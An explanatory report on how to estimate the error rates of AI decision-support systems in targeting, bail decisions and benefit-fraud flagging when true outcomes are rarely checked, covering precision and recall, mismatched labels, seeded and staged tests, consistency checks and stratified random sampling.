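# Estimating the error rates of high-stakes AI decision support when outcomes are rarely checked

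## What counts as an error, and why outcomes are rarely known

AI decision support is software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Armies use it to propose targets, courts and police forces to judge who may prove dangerous, and benefits agencies to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. A wrong output can lead to someone losing their life, liberty or income, but usually nobody knows how often the software errs. The deployer, the institution that uses the system, seldom learns what was true in each case and does not always publish what it learns. Anyone who wants an error rate therefore has to estimate it from partial evidence, and the result depends heavily on definitions that must be settled before counting starts.

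A targeting system takes in surveillance and intelligence data and suggests targets. The US military's Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in one regional command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The software labels possible targets in satellite or drone video and ranks the forces that could strike them. A person checks the labels, selects the target and orders the strike. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

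A threat-assessment system turns a person's record into a score for what that person may do next. American judges consult such scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, set bail or order detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found more than 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions with such tools.

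A fraud-flagging system marks some claims for review, and an official then decides whether to pay, ask for more evidence or investigate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used one since May 2022 on requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending auditor.

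### One table, several error rates

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 5,000 claims for investigation, and 1,000 of those flags are correct.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Every cell in the table is filled in only because the agency is invented. The columns show the ground truth, which is what was actually true whether or not anyone found out. A real agency would know the row totals, 5,000 and 95,000, and little else. With the full table, the basic rates can be calculated by simple division.

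| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are fraudulent | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 1,000 / 5,000 | 20% |
| Recall | Share of fraudulent claims that the system flagged | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest claims that the system flagged | 4,000 / 98,000 | 4.1% |
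| Missed fraud among the unflagged | Share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent | 1,000 / 95,000 | 1.05% |

This system leaves alone 94,000 of the 98,000 honest claimants, or 96%, but 4,000 of its 5,000 flags, or 80%, fall on honest claimants. A press officer could truthfully cite the first figure as the system's accuracy on innocent people, and a critic could just as truthfully cite the second as its error rate. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the 4% of them who are wrongly flagged still far outnumber the fraudulent claimants the system catches.

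The relation between the two descriptions is exact:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the agency's figures, the numerator is 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and precision is 20%. At another agency with the same software, recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 58% if 10% of claims were fraudulent, and about 2.4% if only 0.2% were. So a precision figure from one town, war or benefit does not apply to another, even if the software behaves identically in both.

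Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these rates. The agency's software classifies 95,000 of 100,000 claims (95%) correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would get 98% right. Software can also be about equally accurate for two groups of people but make different kinds of error for each. The argument over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, was mainly about this. According to Liu and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found much the same overall accuracy as the vendor, Northpointe, but also found that when the score was wrong about Black defendants, it tended to be too high.

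Even careful writers can confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a legal analysis of military targeting, Wolf (2025) defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which people who are not targets get classified as targets, which is the false-positive rate in the table above. Later, Wolf supposes that 99% of the people who match a profile really are targets and puts the rate of false positives at 1 in 100, but this describes precision. In the invented agency, a false-positive rate of 1% would put 980 honest claimants under suspicion, while an error rate of 1% among the 5,000 flags would mean 50 wrong flags.

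Recall should also be reported with the share of cases the system flags. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases, and the model caught 33%, less than twice as many. The invented agency's software flags 5% of claims and catches half the fraud, ten times as much as random flagging would, but it is still wrong about most of the people it flags.

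### How the truth goes missing

Nobody checks most cases. DWP is unusually diligent because it reviews a random sample of claims every year, yet for its 2026 estimates it examined 3,998 Universal Credit claims, or 0.07% of claimants, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). It has never separately reviewed benefits that make up around 2% of its spending, and uses assumptions instead. Military surveillance produces far more material than anyone could check. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. Armies buy software like Maven so that analysts don't have to look at everything, and if the software misses a target, analysts will probably miss it too.

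Checking only selected cases gives a partial view that is easy to mistake for a full one. If the invented agency investigates every flag and nothing else, it can learn at best that 1,000 of its 5,000 flags were right. It then knows its precision but not its recall, because the other 1,000 frauds are among the 95,000 claims it did not investigate. Similarly, a bank never sees whether the applicants it turns away would have repaid. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. Selection also distorts comparisons between groups, because an agency that looks harder at one group will tend to find more wrongdoing there, even if the groups do not differ. NAO reports that DWP's own fairness analysis, published in July 2025, showed its model over-referring claimants aged 45 and above and people who were not UK nationals.

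Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome that was forecast. If a judge detains a defendant, the defendant cannot miss the court date, so nobody will see whether a forecast of flight was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such outcomes decision-dependent. To check the forecast, an evaluator has to work out what would have happened under another decision. A strike on a suspected fighter does not change whether the person was a fighter, but it may destroy the phone and papers, and kill the witnesses, that would have settled the question. Similarly, stopping a benefit payment in June does not change whether the claimant had undeclared earnings in March, although by then the claimant may no longer be answering the agency's letters.

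Sometimes someone has looked for errors, but the deployer disputes the finding. The press account of Lavender, a system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza for likely membership of armed groups, is so contested that Wolf uses it as an illustration without assuming it is true. Israel's reply to such reports was partly about what evaluators should measure. It argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes because the deployer holds the records. Commercial secrecy makes this harder, and Liu and colleagues note that vendors of such systems rarely disclose their inputs or methods.

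### The recorded label and the fact behind it

Even complete records may not measure the outcome that matters. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about (Y*) from the label in the database (Y). A court cares whether a released defendant commits another crime, but its files show whether the police arrested that defendant again. Arrests depend on where the police patrol and which victims report, so a score that predicts arrests well can still predict crimes badly.

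In a well-known medical case, an American programme for patients with complex needs used past healthcare costs as its label for medical need. The software looked equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when judged against costs. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had poorer access to care. When researchers judged the same predictions against more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities that more cost data would not have exposed.

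Guerdan and colleagues list five ways in which Y and Y* can come apart:

- Measurement error, where the label is a faulty reading of the thing itself, as arrest is of crime.
- Intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome.
- Selective labels, where an outcome exists on record only for people who received a particular decision.
- Selection bias, where past decision-makers favoured or avoided certain groups, so that the records over-represent some and under-represent others.
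- Confounding, where something absent from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as a remark on the telephone that made a social worker send an investigator.

Measurement error can arise in any task, but the other four arise only where decisions affect outcomes or their recording, as they do in most of the systems considered here.

They conclude that in practice a developer always makes two claims, first that the model predicts the label and second that the label stands for the fact. Testing on held-back data checks only the first. To examine the second, they recommend, among other things, what Chouldechova and colleagues named the Oracle Test, in which the developer asks what worries would remain if the model predicted the label perfectly. Suppose the invented agency's software learned from past investigations and now predicts investigators' verdicts perfectly. Its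 measured error rate would be zero, but it would reproduce every wrongful finding of fraud those investigators made and miss every type of fraud they never recognised.

A second check is to score the model against several labels with different flaws. If a bail score does about equally well on re-arrest, violent re-arrest and missed court dates, the result is less likely to be an artefact of any one label. The check is weaker when all the labels share a flaw, as re-arrest and violent re-arrest do.

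Researchers have mostly not questioned whether the recorded label matches the fact it stands for. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people decide with algorithmic help and found that 66 treated the two as equivalent. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, since in one of the 66 people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, where the recorded and true counts are unlikely to differ. The assumption does harm when readers apply results from such tasks to courts and welfare offices.

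The reason the fact is missing also matters. Liu and colleagues distinguish things nobody can observe, such as all the crime a person actually commits, from things someone could measure but has not, such as a patient's detailed health needs. A claimant's bank balance is measurable, and an agency can determine it more accurately by spending more staff time. Whether the claimant meant to deceive is much harder to observe, and extra staff time can help only to a limited extent.

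### What to settle before counting

An evaluator first has to choose the unit for counting errors, because the error rate can depend heavily on it. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending and 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims. Both figures describe the same errors, and the share of claims is higher because the overpayments are often small relative to the award. In war, the rate per decision can instead be the lower one. If an army destroys ten buildings, nine with a single fighter inside and the tenth with eleven civilians, and kills everyone, then one strike in ten was a mistake, but eleven of the twenty dead are civilians.

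An error rate also depends on the point in the process at which the evaluator measures it. Wolf breaks targeting into stages that can each go wrong. Lawyers may misjudge which groups are lawful targets, the software may put a civilian into such a group, or the army may correctly list a fighter and then find the wrong man, perhaps because it tracked a phone that had changed hands. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war was an identification error, because the planners mistook the embassy for a different building. Errors at successive stages accumulate. If a system classified people correctly nine times in ten and located them correctly nine times in ten, and the two errors were unrelated, only 81% of the resulting strikes would hit a person who belonged on the list. A human check may remove some errors and add others, so the error rate of the flags can differ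 from that of the final decisions, and a report should give both if it can.

Whether a flag is an error also depends on what the agency is looking for. DWP divides overpayments into fraud, claimant error (a wrong or missing statement with no suspicion of intent) and official error, where the department itself made the mistake. A flag on a claimant who was overpaid after misreading a form is correct if the agency is looking for overpayments and incorrect if it is looking for fraud. If 1,500 of the invented agency's 4,000 wrongly flagged claimants turned out to have been overpaid through honest mistakes, the agency could count all overpayments instead of only fraud and report that half its flags were right, without changing the software.

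Changing the definition of an error can change real statistics just as much. The 2026 overpayment rate for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, was 2.3% of spending. That figure excluded a further 3.6% paid to claimants whose condition had improved but whom DWP would not reasonably have expected to know that they should report it. Including those cases more than doubles the rate, to 5.9%. The exclusion is defensible because these claimants were not at fault, but a reader who wants to know how much money was wrongly paid needs the larger number.

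In targeting, the corresponding distinction is between a fighter and someone who merely has ties to fighters. Wolf separates the features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features that only correlate with them. Press reports about Israel's systems mention membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address, none of which makes anyone a lawful target. An evaluator who counts a flag as correct because the person did have such ties is checking the software against its own inputs.

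Records contain the conclusion of a reviewer, investigator or court, which may differ from the ground truth and depends on the standard of proof. DWP's statistics class a case as fraud if there is a suspicion of intent, while its criminal investigators need proof beyond reasonable doubt. DWP says its estimates are "not a measure of proven fraud" and warns against comparing them with convictions. Scoring a flagging system against convictions would therefore give far fewer correct flags than scoring it against suspicions.

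DWP also counts some missing evidence as fraud. When a claimant does not send the documents its reviewers ask for, the department ends the claim, assumes fraud and looks at the case again after four months. It also generally records fraud when a claimant stops engaging after the first contact. Some of these people are surely fraudsters, but others may have been ill, moved house or found work. Until recently, the department could not remove the assumed fraud from its estimate when a Universal Credit claimant came back, because it resumed payment without checking. It now checks, and that change alone cut its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for the year to March 2025 by £130 million. The sum is small beside total overpayments of about £6.2 billion on that benefit, but the assumption matters more when evaluating a model. If a flagging model were scored against these verdicts, every flagged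 claimant who failed to reply would count as a correct flag.

The remaining cases are those where the reviewer cannot decide, which forensic scientists have argued about for decades. For *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), Chumbley, Morris and colleagues sent 173 firearms examiners sets of bullets and asked whether a questioned bullet came from the same gun as two others. The researchers had fired the guns themselves, so they knew the answers. In the 2,842 sets where the questioned bullet came from a different gun, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 20, correctly ruled one out in 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive.

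| Treatment of the 1,861 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as if they were not errors | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Left out | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66% |

The published rate of 0.7% does not count inconclusive answers as errors. There is a case for this, because an examiner who says "inconclusive" has accused nobody, and some bullets may carry too few marks to tell. But examiners in this study gave that answer for 65% of the sets that did not match and only 20% of the sets that did, so they often said "inconclusive" when the correct answer was an exclusion. *The Neglected Error* (2024) reports that the field still has no consensus, and cites the commentator Scurich, who objects that an inconclusive is not "a pass". *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) reports that one large testing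 service scored inconclusives as errors until about 1998 and then stopped, seemingly in part because error rates in ballistics were high.

The same thing happens with flags. Suppose that of 100 flags from the invented agency, 20 are fraud, and that reviewers correctly confirm fraud in 12, correctly clear 28 and cannot settle the other 60. If the agency counts the unsettled flags as correct, 28% of flags were wrong. If it leaves them out, the share is 28 of 40, or 70%. If it counts them as wrong, the share is 88%. The true figure is 80%, which none of the three rules produces. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish all three counts, so that readers can apply a different rule.

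Cases that a reviewer never answers are harder to spot because they often drop out of the published table. In a study of palm prints that Khan and Carriquiry re-examined, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a decision on any pair of prints that did not match. Those 185 decided 2,560 of the 4,070 such pairs assigned to them. Examiners employed outside the United States were 18% of the active participants but made half of the false identifications. They were also over-represented among those who left more than half of their items blank. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that the statistical evidence linking errors to blank items is weak. If the link holds, the examiners most likely to err were also the most likely to leave items blank, and the published error rate is too low. Anyone who sends cases out for review should therefore report both how many they sent and how many were answered.

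## Testing the system on cases whose answers are already known

An evaluator who cannot wait for outcomes can use cases where the answer is already known. These may be cases from old files, scenes from a test range where the evaluator placed every vehicle, or fictitious cases slipped into live work. Such tests can measure recall and the false-positive rate, and some can be run before the software affects anyone. The results apply to real use only to the extent that the test cases resemble the real ones.

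### Held-out cases

The simplest test uses past cases that the developers kept out of training. Software can memorise its training cases, so a good score on those is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of military AI, describes an ordinary test set that developers and testers share and an independent set that only the testers see. The independent set has no cases in common with the other sets, and it includes erroneous inputs and situations missing from the training data. Keeping it secret helps because developers who can see a test tend to adjust the software until it passes, even if they don't intend to cheat.

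Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of positive cases than real life does. A random sample of 1,000 claims from the invented agency would include only about 20 frauds, too few to measure recall well, so the agency might test its software on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims instead. The software would flag 250 of the fraudulent claims and about 20 of the honest ones. More than 90% of its flags would be correct, whereas its precision on the agency's real claims is 20%. The evaluator should take only recall and the false-positive rate from such a test, then calculate precision using the real base rate of 2%.

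The number of fraudulent claims in the test limits how precisely recall can be estimated. If the software catches 50 of 100 fraudulent claims, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 40% to 60%. If it catches 200 of 400, the interval is about 45% to 55%. Neither interval accounts for wrong verdicts in the old files or for kinds of claims that investigators never examined.

### Changed conditions and calibration

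In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report by the news site Defense One, the program did well under ideal conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in oblique views. When testers switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson attributed the poor performance to the training data.

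The figures come from a general's spoken remarks. Simpson did not say how many images the testers used, or whether "accurate" meant the share of missiles found or the share of alerts that were correct. The program was experimental and is now years old, so 25% is not an error rate for any system in use. But the test does show that a new viewing angle can sharply reduce accuracy without lowering the software's confidence.

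Maven's published figures show a similar drop. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The software has changed since then, but an average over all conditions would still hide such a drop, so an evaluator should report results separately for each sensor, type of terrain and kind of weather.

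A system is calibrated if the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

To check whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the evaluator groups the outputs by confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its outputs that were right. Suppose the invented agency's software attaches a probability of fraud to each of its 5,000 flags.

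| Stated probability of fraud | Flags | Actually fraudulent | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| 60% | 1,500 | 400 | 27% |
| 90% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All flags | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

The software is overconfident at every level. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual probability weighted by the number of flags, is 25 percentage points. Claims with higher scores are still more likely to be correctly flagged, so the agency could read "90%" as 60% and investigate those claims first.

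That correction works only while new claims resemble the tested ones. If the Air Force had corrected its program's confidence using the oblique images, on which it performed well, the correction would have changed little, and the program's poor performance on the overhead images would still have been a surprise. Calibration alone also doesn't make a program useful. A program that gave every claim a 2% probability of fraud would be perfectly calibrated for the agency as a whole, but it could not distinguish fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

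### Staged trials

In a staged trial, the evaluator sets up the cases. For example, an army can park missile launchers, decoys and civilian lorries at recorded positions on a test range, let a crew use the software as it would in war, and compare the resulting target list with the record. This tests the sensors, software and crew together. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, so a good score for the software alone cannot replace a staged trial.

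Some tasks have no answer key even when the evaluator designs the scenario. In a 2025 Air Force trial called DASH-2, AI tools proposed plans of attack, some of which were not viable. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the errors were subtle, not blatant. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Several different plans might have worked, so someone with the right expertise had to judge each one. A less expert scorer would have passed more bad plans and reported a lower error rate. It helps to have at least two specialists score every plan separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

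Test ranges are also limited in what they can reproduce. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included unrealistic range conditions and differences between the tested versions and those in service. Most of these systems were ships, aircraft, missiles and similar hardware, but the same shortcomings matter for targeting software, since a new camera angle was enough to make the Air Force's program fail. The false-positive rate is probably the hardest figure to estimate from range tests, because a range has far less variety of people and vehicles than a city.

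### Seeding known cases into live work

Airports have long tested their security screeners by adding fake threats to their ordinary work. In threat image projection, the X-ray system inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The hit rate is the share of added threats that the screener reported, which is the screener's recall on those threats.

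*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined about 1.2 million fictional threats projected into bag images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added threats to 2.9% of bag images. To see whether the hit rate, the share of projected threats that screeners found, reflected real skill, the researchers compared it with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates also did better in the covert tests, but screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a lower share than of the projected ones. An airport can therefore use the hit rate to compare screeners, but not to estimate the share of real threats they would catch.

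Projected threats may be easier to spot partly because some look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images at one airport to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images may undermine the method. Screeners may also have learned to recognise images they had seen before. Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from familiarity and how much from skill. Seeding can also change screeners' behaviour, because it makes threats less rare and people are more likely to miss rare things.

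The airport's data contained no usable false-alarm rate, because the system counted only the real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke the rules on liquids or electronics. To measure false alarms, an evaluator also has to seed cases that are known to be harmless.

Suppose the invented agency's software catches 50% of real fraud. The agency adds 200 fictitious fraudulent claims, modelled on frauds it has caught before, and the software flags 120. Recall on the seeded claims is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. The interval misses the true figure because it allows only for chance, and the seeds lacked the kinds of fraud the agency has not yet recognised. Varied seeds written by outside investigators would reduce the problem, and comparing the seeds with a random sample of live claims would help show how much of the problem remains.

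An evaluator can also add flags already known to be right or wrong to the ones reviewers check. If the agency gives its reviewers 100 wrong flags and they approve 30, the human check removes 70% of errors of that type. Some of the seeded flags should be correct, because wrong ones can't measure how often reviewers reject correct flags. Someone has to keep a list of every seeded flag and withdraw it before an official acts on it. In targeting, seeding recordings or exercises is safer than seeding a live queue, where one missed withdrawal could lead to a strike.

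A question about something that doesn't exist can serve as a seeded case for a language model, because any confident description is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. That figure is the worst result for models of that period and should not be used to estimate the error rates of current ones, but an evaluator could easily repeat the method, for example by asking a model to summarise an intelligence report that was never written.

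### Consistency checks

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can still look for outputs that cannot all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports such outputs in chess, forecasting and bail decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4, then a leading language model, forecast sports records that got better and then worse again, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his or her criminal record. If a worse record should never help a defendant, an evaluator can tell that at least one of the two bail decisions was wrong without knowing whether the defendant deserved bail.

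An evaluator could run such a check on the invented agency's software by taking 1,000 claims at random and copying each one with its documents in a different order. The order should not matter, so both versions should get the same result. If the results differ in 60 pairs, one output in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 outputs, or 3%, are errors. In general, if a share d of the pairs differ on a yes-or-no question, the error rate across both versions is at least d/2. The error rate on the original claims alone might be lower than d/2 if the software made more errors on the reordered copies.

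Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the evaluator should also run unchanged copies to see how many of the differences come from chance. These chance differences count as errors too, but changing the document order did not cause them. The evaluator can also usefully reword the file, replace a name or reorder the options. The details to change should be chosen carefully, because even a new address could bear on whether a claimant is honest if several claims share it.

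Consistency checks can show that an error rate is at least some amount, but a low number of disagreements cannot show that the rate is low. Software that never flagged a claim would pass every check of this kind and miss all 2,000 frauds. A model that treats frequent changes of phone as evidence of membership in an armed group may do so however the evaluator rewords the file, and be wrong about the same innocent people every time.

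### Testing in the US military since 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. A letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), says they reduced authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The letter cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, but the posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the cuts, 30 just after them and 45 in January 2026. Even from the lower starting figure, the office had lost about half its posts by January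 2026.

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because it merged several entries on its list. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months. The public oversight list for September 2025 does not name Maven, but it may omit classified programmes. By the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the letter from Congress, so outsiders have less information.

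The rules in the Department of Defense manual will not cover generative AI, which includes language models, until methods for testing it mature. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces nevertheless used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. DOT&E has begun a project to develop and test procedures for staff who use language models to summarise documents.

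The Pentagon now has less time to test AI models. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and lets a special board waive testing requirements that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but did not assign that work to a particular office or fund it. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to be removed, but argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified. Thirty days is enough for held-out tests and consistency checks if the test cases are ready, but a staged trial with trained crews would be much harder to fit in. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only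 three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

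## Checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases

Seeded and staged cases may differ from real ones. An evaluator can avoid that problem by drawing real cases at random and investigating them properly. A random sample can include kinds of fraud that nobody would have thought to imitate, and the evaluator can estimate the sampling error.

### Drawing, checking and weighting

The evaluator starts with a list of every case the software processed in a given period, flagged or not. Cases missing from the list cannot be selected, so the result does not cover them. The evaluator then divides the list into groups, called strata, and uses a random number generator to draw cases from each. Flagged and unflagged cases should be in separate strata, because a single draw of 1,400 from all the invented agency's claims would contain only about 70 flagged ones.

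Every sampled case needs an equally thorough investigation. If officials demand bank statements from flagged claimants but only glance at the unflagged files, they will overlook fraud in the unflagged files, and the software will seem to miss less fraud than it does. Shuffling the files together and hiding from investigators which ones the software flagged helps prevent this. Investigators also shouldn't swap a difficult case for an easier one or add cases that caught their eye, because the sample would no longer be random. Cases they can't settle stay in the results as unsettled.

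Suppose the agency checks 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged claims and settles all of them correctly.

| | Claims | Checked | Frauds found | Fraud rate (95% interval) | Estimated frauds in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% (16% to 24%) | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% (0.55% to 2.0%) | 1,045 |

Each checked flag represents 12.5 flags (5,000 / 400), and each checked unflagged claim represents 95 claims (95,000 / 1,000). With these weights, the agency estimates that there are 80 × 12.5 + 11 × 95 = 2,045 frauds, close to the true 2,000. It estimates recall as 1,000 / 2,045, or 49%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 88%, because the software flagged 80 of the 91 frauds found.

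For the flagged claims, the usual formula for a 95% interval works well:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 20% ± 3.9 points

If the agency repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The margin depends mostly on the number of cases checked, so 400 checks would give about the same margin for 5 million flags as for 5,000. To halve the margin, the agency would need about four times as many checks. The formula is unreliable when investigators find only a few frauds, so the interval for the unflagged claims comes from the exact binomial method, which most statistics software includes.

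### Why misses are expensive to measure

The interval for the unflagged claims is narrow, but it applies to 95,000 people, so the software could have missed anywhere from about 520 to about 1,860 frauds. If it caught 1,000, its recall could be anywhere from 35% to 66%, even after the agency has carried out 1,400 investigations.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from having found only 11 frauds among the unflagged claims. When a property is rare, the standard error of its estimated rate, as a share of that rate, is about 1/√k, where k is the number of cases found. That is 30% for 11 frauds and 10% for 100. At a true rate of 1.05%, investigators would need to check about 9,500 unflagged claims to find 100 frauds, nearly twice the number of flags the agency receives. The agency would then know recall to within about 5 percentage points.

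The software's own scores can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 missed frauds are among the 5,000 claims that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If the agency drew 300 of its 1,000 checks from those claims and 700 from the other 90,000, the standard error on the number of missed frauds would fall from about 306 to 192. A simple random sample would need about 2,500 checks to match that precision. But investigators would probably find only one or two frauds among the 700, and each would add about 129 to the estimate, so the agency should still check many low-scoring claims.

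When a random check finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A rate higher than 3/n would therefore probably have produced at least one error. Finding no fraud in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would put the rate below about 0.3%, or 285 missed frauds.

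After only 100 checks that find no fraud, the limit is 3%, which allows for 2,850 missed frauds and a recall as low as 26%. The invented agency, which misses 1,000 frauds, would find none of them in 100 checks about one time in three. A statement that "a spot check found no missed cases" therefore means little unless it includes the number of cases checked.

### Using a small checked sample to correct machine labels

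An agency that can't afford 9,500 investigations might have a language model label every file. The model would make mistakes, but people can check a random sample of the files to estimate how far its labels are off on average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine the model's labels with the checked sample to get a valid confidence interval without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. A more accurate model gives a narrower interval.

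*PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies with auxiliary data, gives the formula for a mean:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

f(X) is the machine's label for a case, and Y is the checked answer. The first term averages the labels over the N unchecked cases. The second term removes the machine's bias by averaging the difference between the answer and the label over the n checked cases.

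Suppose a language model labels 1,128 (1.2%) of the invented agency's 94,000 unchecked, unflagged claims as fraudulent. It also labels 14 of the 1,000 checked claims as fraudulent, including nine of the 11 real frauds. Since it overcounts by three claims in 1,000, the corrected estimate is 1.2% − 0.3% = 0.9%. The sample alone gave 1.1%, but the model labeled 1.4% of the sample as fraudulent and only 1.2% of the unchecked claims, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more suspicious claims. The margin of error shrinks from about 0.65 percentage points to 0.5, as if the agency had checked about 1,500 claims instead of 1,000. Both margins are rough because they rest on so few frauds.

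Poor labels can make the estimate less precise. If the model had labelled 30 of the checked claims as fraudulent and still caught only nine of the 11 frauds, the margin would grow to about 0.9 points, and the agency would get a smaller margin from the checked sample alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the labels in both terms by a weight, λ, chosen from the data. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the checked sample, and when λ is 1, it is the formula above. For the poor model, the best λ is about 0.3, which cuts the margin to just under 0.6 points. The language model must not have learned from the checked claims, or its labels will look more accurate on them than on the rest.

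The correction also needs a sample that meets two requirements, which Dell and Rambachan (2026) give in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*: the researcher must be willing to defend the way the truth is measured, and the checked cases must come from the population the researcher is studying. Last year's investigations at another agency would not meet the second requirement.

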